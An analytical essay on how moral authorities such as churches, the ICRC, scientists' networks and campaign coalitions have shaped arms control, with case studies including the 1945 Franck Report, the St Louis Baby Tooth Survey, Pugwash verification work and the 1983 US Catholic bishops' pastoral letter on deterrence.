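# Churches, the Red Cross, scientists and campaigns in arms control, and what their record suggests for AI

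## Who the moral authorities are and how their influence can be judged

Arms control limits, by agreement, the weapons that states build, keep or use. Governments negotiate and carry out the agreements, but groups without armies have influenced many of them. The founders of the Red Cross pressed for the first Geneva Convention, which states adopted in 1864. In the twentieth century, physicists argued for an end to nuclear tests, popes and bishops questioned nuclear deterrence, and coalitions of charities and survivors campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter bomblets over a wide area). Some of these groups now ask for limits on weapons that select their own targets and on the most capable AI models.

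A body has moral authority when states heed it because they trust it to speak for conscience, victims or knowledge, even though it has no force, money or votes to compel them. Some scholars think "authority" is too strong a word. Pinto (2013), reviewing the book *Who Governs the Globe?*, suggested that expertise and principle are only sources of influence, with much less reach than the authority of states. The choice of word matters little here, because either way we need to explain why a government would listen to a pope who cannot order it to scrap a missile.

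Hall's *Moral Authority as a Power Resource* compares moral authority with money, which buys things because people accept it by convention. Moral authority likewise influences rulers only where they recognise it as a reason to act. In medieval Europe, Hall's example, kings and popes both drew their right to rule from a sacred order, so a pope could depose an emperor. Modern states share no such order, so a body that wants to influence them has to appeal to something they do recognise, such as a treaty they have signed, a scientific finding or a photograph of an injured child.

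### Four kinds of body

Writers usually call these bodies "non-state", a word that fits none of the four kinds perfectly.

Churches base their standing on the claim of popes and bishops to teach right and wrong, and on their members, who include voters, soldiers and government ministers. The Catholic Church also has a diplomatic service. Its central government, the Holy See, has a legal personality separate from that of Vatican City, the territory where it sits. The Holy See Mission's *Our History* describes it as able to enter into treaties "as the juridical equal of a State" and counts full diplomatic relations with 183 countries. The Holy See is a permanent observer at the United Nations, where a 2004 General Assembly resolution, reprinted in the Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, lets it speak, reply and circulate documents, but not vote or put forward candidates.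 The Holy See says it chose this status to stay neutral in political disputes.

A pope can preach against a weapon while papal diplomats help to write the treaty against it. The Holy See joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1971 and voted for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Holy See*. Its foreign secretary signed the ban treaty on the day it opened for signature, as Holy See Press Office's *Signing and ratification by the Holy See* (2017) announced. Other churches have no such diplomatic role. The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, could only welcome the same treaty and thank the states that had signed it, Sight Magazine reported.

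The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement consists of national societies, their international federation and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva. The ICRC matters most for weapons law. It is a private association under the Swiss civil code (ICRC, *Our mandate and mission*), but states gave it a mandate in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. In wars between states, it has the right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. It also has a broad right of initiative (ICRC, 2017), so it may offer its services to the warring parties unasked. Because its standing depends on taking no side, it can argue about what a weapon does to people, but hardly about whose cause is just.

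The ICRC has long worked to develop the law on weapons. Its president described this history in an address to the *Second Round Table of Experts on Battlefield Laser Weapons* (1991). In February 1918 the ICRC published an appeal against poison gas, then lobbied governments and the League of Nations until states signed a ban on chemical warfare in 1925. In the 1970s it hosted two expert meetings on modern weapons, and the president called the 1980 convention on conventional weapons their direct outcome. This is the ICRC's account of its own success. Governments in 1925 had also seen gas used on their own troops, and the address does not separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the ICRC's campaign.

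Scientists' groups, such as the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War, owe their standing to their expertise. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on activists who work across borders, found that such influence tends to be greatest before negotiations start, while ideas are still forming. It depends on a reputation for objectivity, and experts who lose that reputation often lose their influence too. The word "non-state" doesn't quite fit these groups either, because Soviet scientists all worked for their government. Yet one of the reviewed books, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, credits them and their Western colleagues with preparing the ground for a peaceful end to the Cold War.

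Campaign coalitions are alliances of private organisations from many countries against a particular weapon. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines is the best-known, and Stop Killer Robots is its counterpart for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The coalitions' standing comes from their closeness to victims, since their members clear mines, treat the wounded or are survivors themselves. Critics ask to whom such coalitions answer, and whether organisations from rich countries can speak for people in poor ones. Price replies that critics should say whom they are comparing the coalitions with, since corporations also influence governments and are not elected either. That is a fair answer to the charge that campaigners usurp democratic politics, but a weaker answer to the concern about rich and poor countries, and Price concedes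 that activists ignore such concerns at their peril. Some advocacy groups also receive generous funding from governments, companies and foundations, which further complicates the question of whom they answer to.

### The law they appeal to

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, regulates conduct in war regardless of who was right to fight. Arguments about weapons rely mostly on two of its principles. The first, distinction, is the duty to direct attacks at fighters and not at civilians. Using a weapon breaches this duty, however careful the user, if nobody can aim it at a particular military target or contain its effects. The second, the rule against unnecessary suffering, protects soldiers. An army may kill or disable its enemies, but it may not use weapons that injure them more than military need requires. A conference in St Petersburg in 1868 renounced small exploding bullets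 on that ground, because an ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action and the explosion only made the wound worse.

Both rules require someone to judge how much military need there is and how bad the injuries are. Armed forces know more than outsiders about the need, but surgeons and survivors may know more about the injuries. The Red Cross and the campaigns have had much of their influence by informing the judgement about injuries.

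Churches and campaigners also invoke the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. It says that people not covered by the treaties remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Some lawyers read it narrowly, as a reminder that customary law still binds states when no treaty covers the case, while others hold that public revulsion can itself help to make a weapon unlawful. The narrow reading looks safer, because the International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and still could not decide whether their use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Even so, the clause puts the word "conscience" into a legal text, which bishops and campaigners can cite when they argue with government lawyers.

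The negotiations are often held in Geneva, at meetings of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title, as given in United Nations (2025) papers, refers to weapons deemed "Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects", which correspond to the rules on unnecessary suffering and distinction. The convention is a framework of general provisions. The actual limits are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, which states join separately, so a new kind of weapon calls for a new protocol.

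The difficulty is the consensus rule, which lets any of the CCW's 128 parties stop a decision by objecting, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained in its report on the latest conference, in November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but after five days of objections "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the protocol had become an "instrument" with no settled legal status. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for such a treaty.

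One argument for the consensus rule is that Russia, China and the United States may actually keep to a text they have all let pass, whereas a majority can adopt strong wording that binds only states that would have complied anyway. But the rule leaves moral authorities in a weak position. Organisations that attend as observers speak by long-standing practice, as *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) noted on the eve of the conference, and a single government can contest that practice.

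### How a norm spreads, and the realist objection

A norm is a shared expectation about what states should or should not do, whether or not it is law. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the best-known account of how norms spread, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) divide a norm's life into three stages.

A new norm starts with persuasion by people known as norm entrepreneurs, who try to make something that governments regard as normal look wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan who had seen the battlefield of Solferino in 1859, did this for the treatment of the wounded, and the Red Cross, which he helped to found, promoted the idea. If enough states are persuaded, the process reaches a tipping point. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm with little pressure at home, because others have adopted it and they want to look legitimate, to belong or to be well thought of.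 Eventually, following the norm becomes a habit, as with the rule against shooting at medics, which hardly anyone now debates.

The article's clearest numbers are on women's suffrage. The campaign for it in the United States began at the Seneca Falls convention in 1848. By 1930, more than eighty years later, twenty countries had given women the vote, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Twenty was then about a third of all countries, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before that share adopts it. The landmine ban fits the pattern: about 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed one that December.

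It also matters which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because they produced them, while a country that had never made or used landmines was not. A treaty can gain many ratifications without the critical states, as the ban on nuclear weapons did. It took effect on 22 January 2021, following the rule, recorded by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that it would do so ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. Those fifty states were about a quarter of the world's total, and none of them had nuclear weapons.

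The model works well as a description but predicts little. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to tell in advance where it will, and that many norms never reach a tipping point. They do report one proposal, by Sikkink and the political scientist Margaret Keck, that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short. In earlier work on chemical weapons, Richard Price doubted that such intrinsic qualities explain much, arguing that gas is no more terrible than other weapons that states continue to use.

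Realists, who hold that states act mainly on power and security, make a more basic objection. They argue that states accept only limits that do little to weaken them, so they give up weapons of low military utility, meaning those that help their forces little compared with the alternatives, and keep the ones that matter. On this view, moral authorities add only ceremony to decisions that defence ministries had already made. If this is right, we should expect the parties to a ban to be mostly states that never owned or wanted the weapon, and we should expect parties to break their promises when a serious war comes.

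Research on activism partly supports this. Price reports a finding that activists often need leaders who already care about their country's reputation, and asks whether advocacy then works best where it is least needed. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, notes that scholars long treated peace and security as a hard case for campaigners. There are two replies. First, Evangelista found scientists who told Soviet and American leaders the opposite of what they wanted to hear and still changed policy, which is evidence against the view that politicians merely use experts as cover. Second, the military disadvantage of a rule is partly a matter of belief. The early Red Cross had to convince commanders that they could spare the wounded and still win, after which the rule was easy to accept. To decide between the two views, we need cases in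 which a state gave up a weapon that its own forces used and wanted to keep.

### Three levels of success

Claims that a campaign "worked" often fail to distinguish three different results. A government may change what it says about its policy, for instance by declaring a weapon unacceptable or by starting to defend in public what it used to do without comment. It may join a treaty. Or it may change its conduct, for instance by no longer using the weapon, closing the production line or destroying the stockpile. Price cites a similar range of goals from Keck and Sikkink, from getting an issue onto the agenda to changing what governments do.

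Influence at one level may not extend to the others. When the United States explained in the 1990s why it still needed landmines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as evidence that the norm existed, since otherwise there would have been nothing to justify. But the mines stayed in place. Stigma, meaning disapproval strong enough to damage a state's reputation, had affected American statements but not American conduct in Korea. The opposite can also happen, when a non-party (a state outside a treaty) quietly stops buying or exporting what the treaty forbids. Conduct is the level that matters to the people exposed to the weapons, but changes in it are the hardest to credit to anyone, because armies retire weapons for reasons of their own.

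The evidence is also biased toward successful campaigns. Price sees some merit in the complaint that scholars of norms study successes and neglect failures. Most of the cases come from six agreements made between 1963 and 2017, all of which at least became treaties.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests everywhere except underground) | 1963 | 1963 | Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union |
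| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1980 | 1983 | United Nations conference |
| CCW Protocol IV (blinding laser weapons) | 1995 | 1998 | CCW, by consensus |
| Mine Ban Convention (anti-personnel landmines) | 1997 | 1999 | Separate process outside the CCW |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | 2010 | Separate process outside the CCW |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 2021 | United Nations conference, by vote |

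## Expert evidence and contact between rivals: scientists and nuclear weapons

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to argue for limits on it, but their first attempts failed. In the summer of 1945, staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, sent two appeals to Washington. Few people knew more about the weapon, but the appeals had almost no effect on how the United States used it.

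### The appeals of 1945

A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck finished the first appeal, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), on 11 June. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States would then use it on Japan only if the United Nations and the American public approved.

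The committee's reasoning was mostly strategic. Physicists in other countries already knew the basic science, so secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. The committee expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb four years later. The committee argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that it would need real controls, such as resident inspectors who rationed uranium ore or accounts that tracked every pound of it. A country that had built the bomb in secret and used it without warning would struggle to win the trust an agreement required. The committee advised American leaders to delay even a demonstration if they thought an agreement unlikely, since showing the bomb would start the race sooner.

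Franck carried the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, attached a note complaining that the committee ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody is sure that Stimson read the report, but its arguments reached his office. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, lists a memorandum of 26 June in which Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised them.

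By then the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had recommended using it on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, which included Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, agreed on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

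Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, tried again in July with a petition that 69 colleagues signed. His early drafts had opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked President Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), it passed from Szilard to Compton, to an army officer, and then to Groves, who did not forward it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

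Secrecy was a major reason the scientists failed. They could not publish, so they could reach only officials who had already decided otherwise, and an opponent of the petition controlled its delivery. Disagreement among the experts also hurt, because Stimson could choose the advice that suited the existing plan. Scientists on both sides agreed that Truman should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and Burr's documents show that the Interim Committee took up this proposal. But Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The petition might well have failed even if it had reached Truman. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, concluded that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb.

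### Fallout in milk and teeth

After the war, scientists could argue in public, and members of Franck's committee helped to start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nuclear tests became one of the things scientists argued about. In March 1954 Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands, released about 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and gave dozens of islanders dangerous doses of radiation. Everyone else received much smaller doses, because explosions threw radioactive material into the stratosphere and rain brought it down around the world. One component, strontium-90, behaves like calcium. Plants absorb it from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth.

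American officials knew much of this before the public did. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) describes Project Sunshine, a secret study in which the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, collected more than 1,500 human samples. Many came from dead children whose parents had not consented. In November 1954 the commission's head of biology told its advisers that strontium-90 in New York's milk had increased.

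More than 2,000 American scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's 1957 appeal against nuclear testing within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence"; Oppenheimer's panel had said much the same of itself in 1945. In January 1958 Pauling took a worldwide petition to the United Nations. The bound copy at Oregon State University lists Pauling and 9,234 others, and Time later put the total at 11,021 scientists from 49 countries, including more than 200 from the Soviet Union. The signatories thought control was still feasible because only three countries had the bomb, and they hoped a test ban would lead to wider disarmament, The Harvard Crimson reported.

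Pauling's opponents attacked his politics. A Senate subcommittee questioned him twice in 1960. He refused to name the people who had helped gather signatures because he expected reprisals against them, according to the news report *Anti-Test Campaign*. The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961) reported that the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" in March 1961. A petition shows how many experts hold an opinion but gives a sceptical senator nothing to check, so the argument easily turns to who the signatories are.

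The St Louis Baby Tooth Survey produced evidence that people could check. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that health agencies measure radioactivity in children's milk teeth. That December a group of St Louis scientists and residents started the survey. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and the survey received 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's own leaflet, *Baby Tooth Survey*. Each child received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The US Public Health Service gave the laboratory a grant of $197,454, although another part of the government had studied the same question in secret.

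Teeth suit this purpose because a finished crown hardly exchanges minerals with the rest of the body, so it retains strontium-90 that the child absorbed while the crown was forming. Researchers at Washington University sorted the teeth by type, place, date of birth and whether the baby had been bottle-fed, ground them to powder and measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium.

Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the early results in 1961 in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which covered 20,439 teeth. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The figure for those born in late 1954 was 0.588, just over three times as much. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that children born in 1963 had about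 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

Harold Rosenthal, the chemist who ran the laboratory, worked out how closely teeth followed milk. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found a straight-line relationship:

*tooth level = K × milk level*

Both levels are in picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and K depends on the type of tooth. About 32% of an incisor's crown forms before birth. During pregnancy, the mother's whole diet contained about 1.6 times the level in milk, and about 18% of the dietary level carried over to the fetus. The other 68% of the crown forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby drank little but milk and about 80% of the level in milk carried over to the baby. K is therefore (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 1.0 × 0.80), or about 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal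 reported. Anyone who knew the level in the local milk could estimate the level in a local child's teeth.

The survey established that children whose parents had posted in their teeth had been exposed to fallout, but none of this proved that fallout had made a child ill. In the early 1970s Rosenthal still described the biological effects as unknown. Alvarez and Mangano cite one later estimate of 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans and another of at least 395,000 excess deaths, though the two use different methods and cover different fallout. Evidence of exposure still affected the burden of proof, because officials who wanted more tests now had to explain why parents should accept the exposure.

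The survey's organisers sent results to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who discussed them with the president. In August 1963 Eric Reiss, a doctor and Louise Reiss's husband, told the Senate that it should approve the Partial Test Ban Treaty partly because fallout was building up in people. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped to lead the campaign, later said that parents' letters had persuaded senators because the writers could explain exactly why strontium-90 was dangerous.

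Commoner had a stake in that story, and so does Mangano, who directs the organisation that inherited the leftover teeth. The dates also limit how much the survey can have influenced the treaty. Negotiators finished the treaty in July 1963, before Reiss testified. Children lose their incisors at about six or seven, so nobody could yet measure the milk teeth of children born in 1963. Senators could have known of a threefold rise, or perhaps a sevenfold one, but not a fiftyfold one. They approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the two-thirds required. The survey probably did more to widen that margin than to bring about the treaty.

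### Pugwash and the problem of detecting tests

Other scientists concentrated on persuading each other. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. In July 1957, twenty-two people from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants attended as individuals and talked in private, so a Soviet physicist could explore an idea without committing the Soviet government to it, and an American who advised the White House could hear how others reacted.

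Governments soon used scientists in a similar way. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide whether outsiders could detect violations of a test ban. They agreed that about 170 land stations and some ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests if negotiations began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

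The technical agreement broke down sooner. New American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Opponents of a ban also claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. The physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who later worked on the problem, call that claim exaggerated in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026). They also describe the Soviet side as "paranoid" about the number of on-site inspections Washington demanded.

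To get round the dispute, American and Soviet scientists in Pugwash suggested in 1962 that sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", could reduce the need for inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December and offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand only to seven. Khrushchev complained that American contacts had led him to believe three would be enough. His complaint shows a weakness of informal talks, in which a remark by a well-connected scientist or diplomat can sound like an offer.

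The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by allowing underground tests and banning only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside.

### Persuading Soviet colleagues about missile defence

By the early 1960s both superpowers were also developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Most people, and most Soviet officials, thought a defence against nuclear attack was obviously good. The American scientists Jack Ruina, who had directed a Pentagon research agency, and Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist, argued the opposite at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India.

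Their argument depends on how each side responds to the other. Suppose one country builds interceptors. Its rival then fears that a first strike could destroy most of its missiles and that the interceptors could stop the rest. To make sure it can retaliate, the rival builds more missiles, which costs less than building the interceptors to stop them. The first country sees the new missiles and expands its own forces. Both end up poorer and more heavily armed, and in a crisis each has more reason to fire first.

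Soviet leaders were slow to accept this argument. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. A smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash kept discussing the question. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each.

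The idea lasted in Moscow. After President Reagan announced a space-based missile defence in 1983, the physicist Roald Sagdeev led studies that advised the Soviet leadership not to copy it and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. In a reply quoted by von Hippel and colleagues, the Federation of American Scientists said it wanted the treaty "strengthened rather than weakened".

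### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

That exchange led to visits, which led to the most practical of the scientists' projects. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped underground tests without waiting for the United States, where a mass movement had recently demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons. Reagan declined to join him. People had long questioned whether anyone could verify such a pause.

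In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, obtained approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Their Soviet colleagues came to Nevada two years later.

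The teams chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because small nuclear tests can be easier to detect at those frequencies. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, a distant earthquake fills the trace at low frequencies, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stands out as a sharp peak between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. The scientists also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the local rock carried seismic signals.

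The first stations could not test whether monitoring would catch a determined cheat, because the Soviet pause lasted through 1986 and there were no Soviet nuclear tests to detect. But their installation showed that Moscow would let foreigners place instruments near its main test site, after decades in which Soviet fear of inspections had blocked a full test ban. In 1989 the same network tackled another objection, American negotiators' claim that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive checks. Velikhov borrowed a Soviet warship for a day, and a detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead 70 metres away.

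American policy changed more slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the United States stopped testing in 1992, and its collapse may explain the halt at least as well as the seismometers do. The law that imposed the halt also required talks on a complete ban. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

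### Did the scientists make the difference?

*Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's study of the Soviet side from Khrushchev to Gorbachev, makes the boldest claim for the scientists. Price quotes his description of the contacts as a "long-term education project", in which Soviet scientists absorbed ideas from abroad and took them to leaders when the leaders were ready to listen. Evangelista also explains why the effects differed between countries. The Soviet system gave scientists few routes to policymakers, but a leader they had persuaded could act at once. American scientists could easily reach Congress and the press, but so could their opponents. Velikhov's weekend and the Senate's six years fit this explanation well. Soviet scientists' influence was also fragile, because it depended on who was in the Kremlin.

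In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of the book, Abrams (2001) finds the case powerful and credits the scientists' personal credibility with getting them a hearing. Evidence that someone got a hearing is easier to find than evidence that it changed a decision, because letters and memoirs record meetings, while the Soviet leadership often left little record of its reasons.

Emanuel Adler made a related argument in 1992, using the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want governments to act on them. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, the Kennedy administration brought many of them into government, and their ideas then spread to Moscow. Politicians played a large part because they chose these experts over others who wanted to win the arms race. Adler's experts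 were also insiders, some of whom designed nuclear strategy, so it would be odd to count their influence as a victory for outsiders with moral authority.

Public evidence and private contact may have helped each other. Price reports disarmament researcher Rebecca Johnson's argument that mass protest makes politicians nervous, and they then turn to moderate experts for a proposal they can accept. In 1963 parents were worried about fallout in milk, and scientists could offer a test ban that needed no inspectors.

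The main rival explanation for that treaty is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders into concluding it within ten months. Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. But the crisis explains the treaty's timing better than its content, because the United States had already proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959 and again in August 1962. Scientists had helped make fallout a political problem and had spent years working on how to detect tests, so a limited ban was available when the two leaders wanted an agreement.

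Cost is a stronger alternative explanation in the case of missile defence. The American system survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie, and Soviet leaders had good reason to stop racing against a richer and more advanced competitor. Yet both governments kept buying expensive offensive missiles after 1972, so they were willing to spend heavily on weapons they thought would work. The scientists argued that interceptors would not work well enough to justify the response they provoked. Some of the Soviet engineers' later reviews of space weapons suggest that they could have reached that conclusion alone, so the talks may have sped up a change of mind that was coming anyway.

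The test ban ended atmospheric testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. It then declined more slowly than radioactive decay alone would predict, and Rosenthal concluded that fresh strontium was still arriving. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, were still testing in the open air. The most damaging objection to calling the treaty a success is that testing continued underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and their weapons designers lost little that they needed. The public campaign also lost its best evidence, because explosions deep under Nevada left almost no strontium in children's teeth.

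## Moral teaching and mass protest: churches and nuclear deterrence

After the test ban, the superpowers kept adding to their arsenals, and their governments said they kept the weapons so that nobody would ever use them. This policy, called deterrence, aims to prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with unbearable retaliation. Scientists, who could measure fallout, could not settle whether a state may threaten something it would be wrong to do. In the early 1980s, as the Cold War worsened, churches took up that question and helped bring huge crowds out to protest.

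Churches can influence a government through teaching, organising and, in the Catholic Church's case, diplomacy. Members who accept the clergy's teaching may vote differently or, if they serve in the armed forces, refuse an order. Teaching works only if members hear it. Parishes can organise because they already have meeting rooms, newsletters and people who know one another, though they need volunteers. Diplomacy doesn't depend on members listening or volunteering, but it puts little electoral pressure on a government.

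### The American bishops' letter

The most thorough attempt at teaching was the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a letter addressed mainly to American Catholics. A committee under Archbishop Joseph Bernardin began work after the bishops' meeting of November 1980 and produced three drafts between June 1982 and the spring of 1983. It consulted protesters and officials who had been responsible for American nuclear strategy. It also relied on a study by the Vatican's academy of sciences, which had concluded that doctors could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear war, so prevention was the only remedy.

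In January 1983 the drafters discussed the text with European bishops at the Vatican. Pope John Paul II asked the drafters to separate official church teaching from their practical applications of it, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. The text therefore presented some points, such as the ban on deliberately killing civilians, as binding on every Catholic. Its views on particular weapons were only recommendations, which a Catholic senator could reject in good conscience.

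The Reagan administration lobbied hard over the drafts. Reagan had won the Catholic vote in 1980 by only 47% to 46%, and some advisers feared losing it, according to *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study based on White House files. In April 1982 Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic working in the Education Department, told the White House chief of staff that the administration should "seize the peace initiative" among Catholics. In July Kraemer and Linhard gave the national security adviser, William Clark, a reply to send to Clare Boothe Luce, a prominent Catholic who had asked what the White House thought of the first draft (*Letter to Clare Boothe Luce Commenting on Draft Pastoral Letter*, 1982). Vernon Walters, a Catholic ambassador, visited the pope. Newspaper columnists reported that the purpose was to restrain the bishops, though others disputed this. An anonymous memo that circulated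 in the administration that December proposed dividing the bishops by talking about abortion.

Clark made the official case in a seven-page letter that reached the bishops during their November 1982 meeting, according to Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb*. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reported that Clark, a Catholic, complained that the draft ignored American proposals for steep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The White House feared that the bishops would build pressure for the United States to disarm alone.

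The lobbying achieved little. The second draft had called on the superpowers to "halt" new nuclear weapons. The third changed this to "curb", but the bishops restored "halt" at their final meeting in Chicago. Reagan's officials did win two additions, which acknowledged the administration's interest in arms control and its stated opposition to targeting civilians. On 3 May 1983 the bishops approved the letter by 238 votes to 9.

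### Accepting deterrence on conditions

The bishops' conference, now the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), first addressed the use of nuclear weapons. It held that nobody may deliberately attack civilians, even in retaliation after an enemy has destroyed American cities. It also held that nobody may start a nuclear war, because former officials had testified that commanders probably could not keep it small. This second judgment conflicted with the strategy of NATO, which threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops accepted that NATO would need time to build up another defence.

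They were also sceptical about limited retaliation. They asked whether leaders under attack would have enough information or time to keep a nuclear exchange within bounds, and placed the burden of proof on those who believed it could stay limited.

The bishops found deterrence harder to judge. Officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But their advisers told them that American plans listed 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and officials conceded that a large exchange would kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. The bishops replied that killing on that scale would be wrong even if nobody intended it, because no military gain could be in proportion to it.

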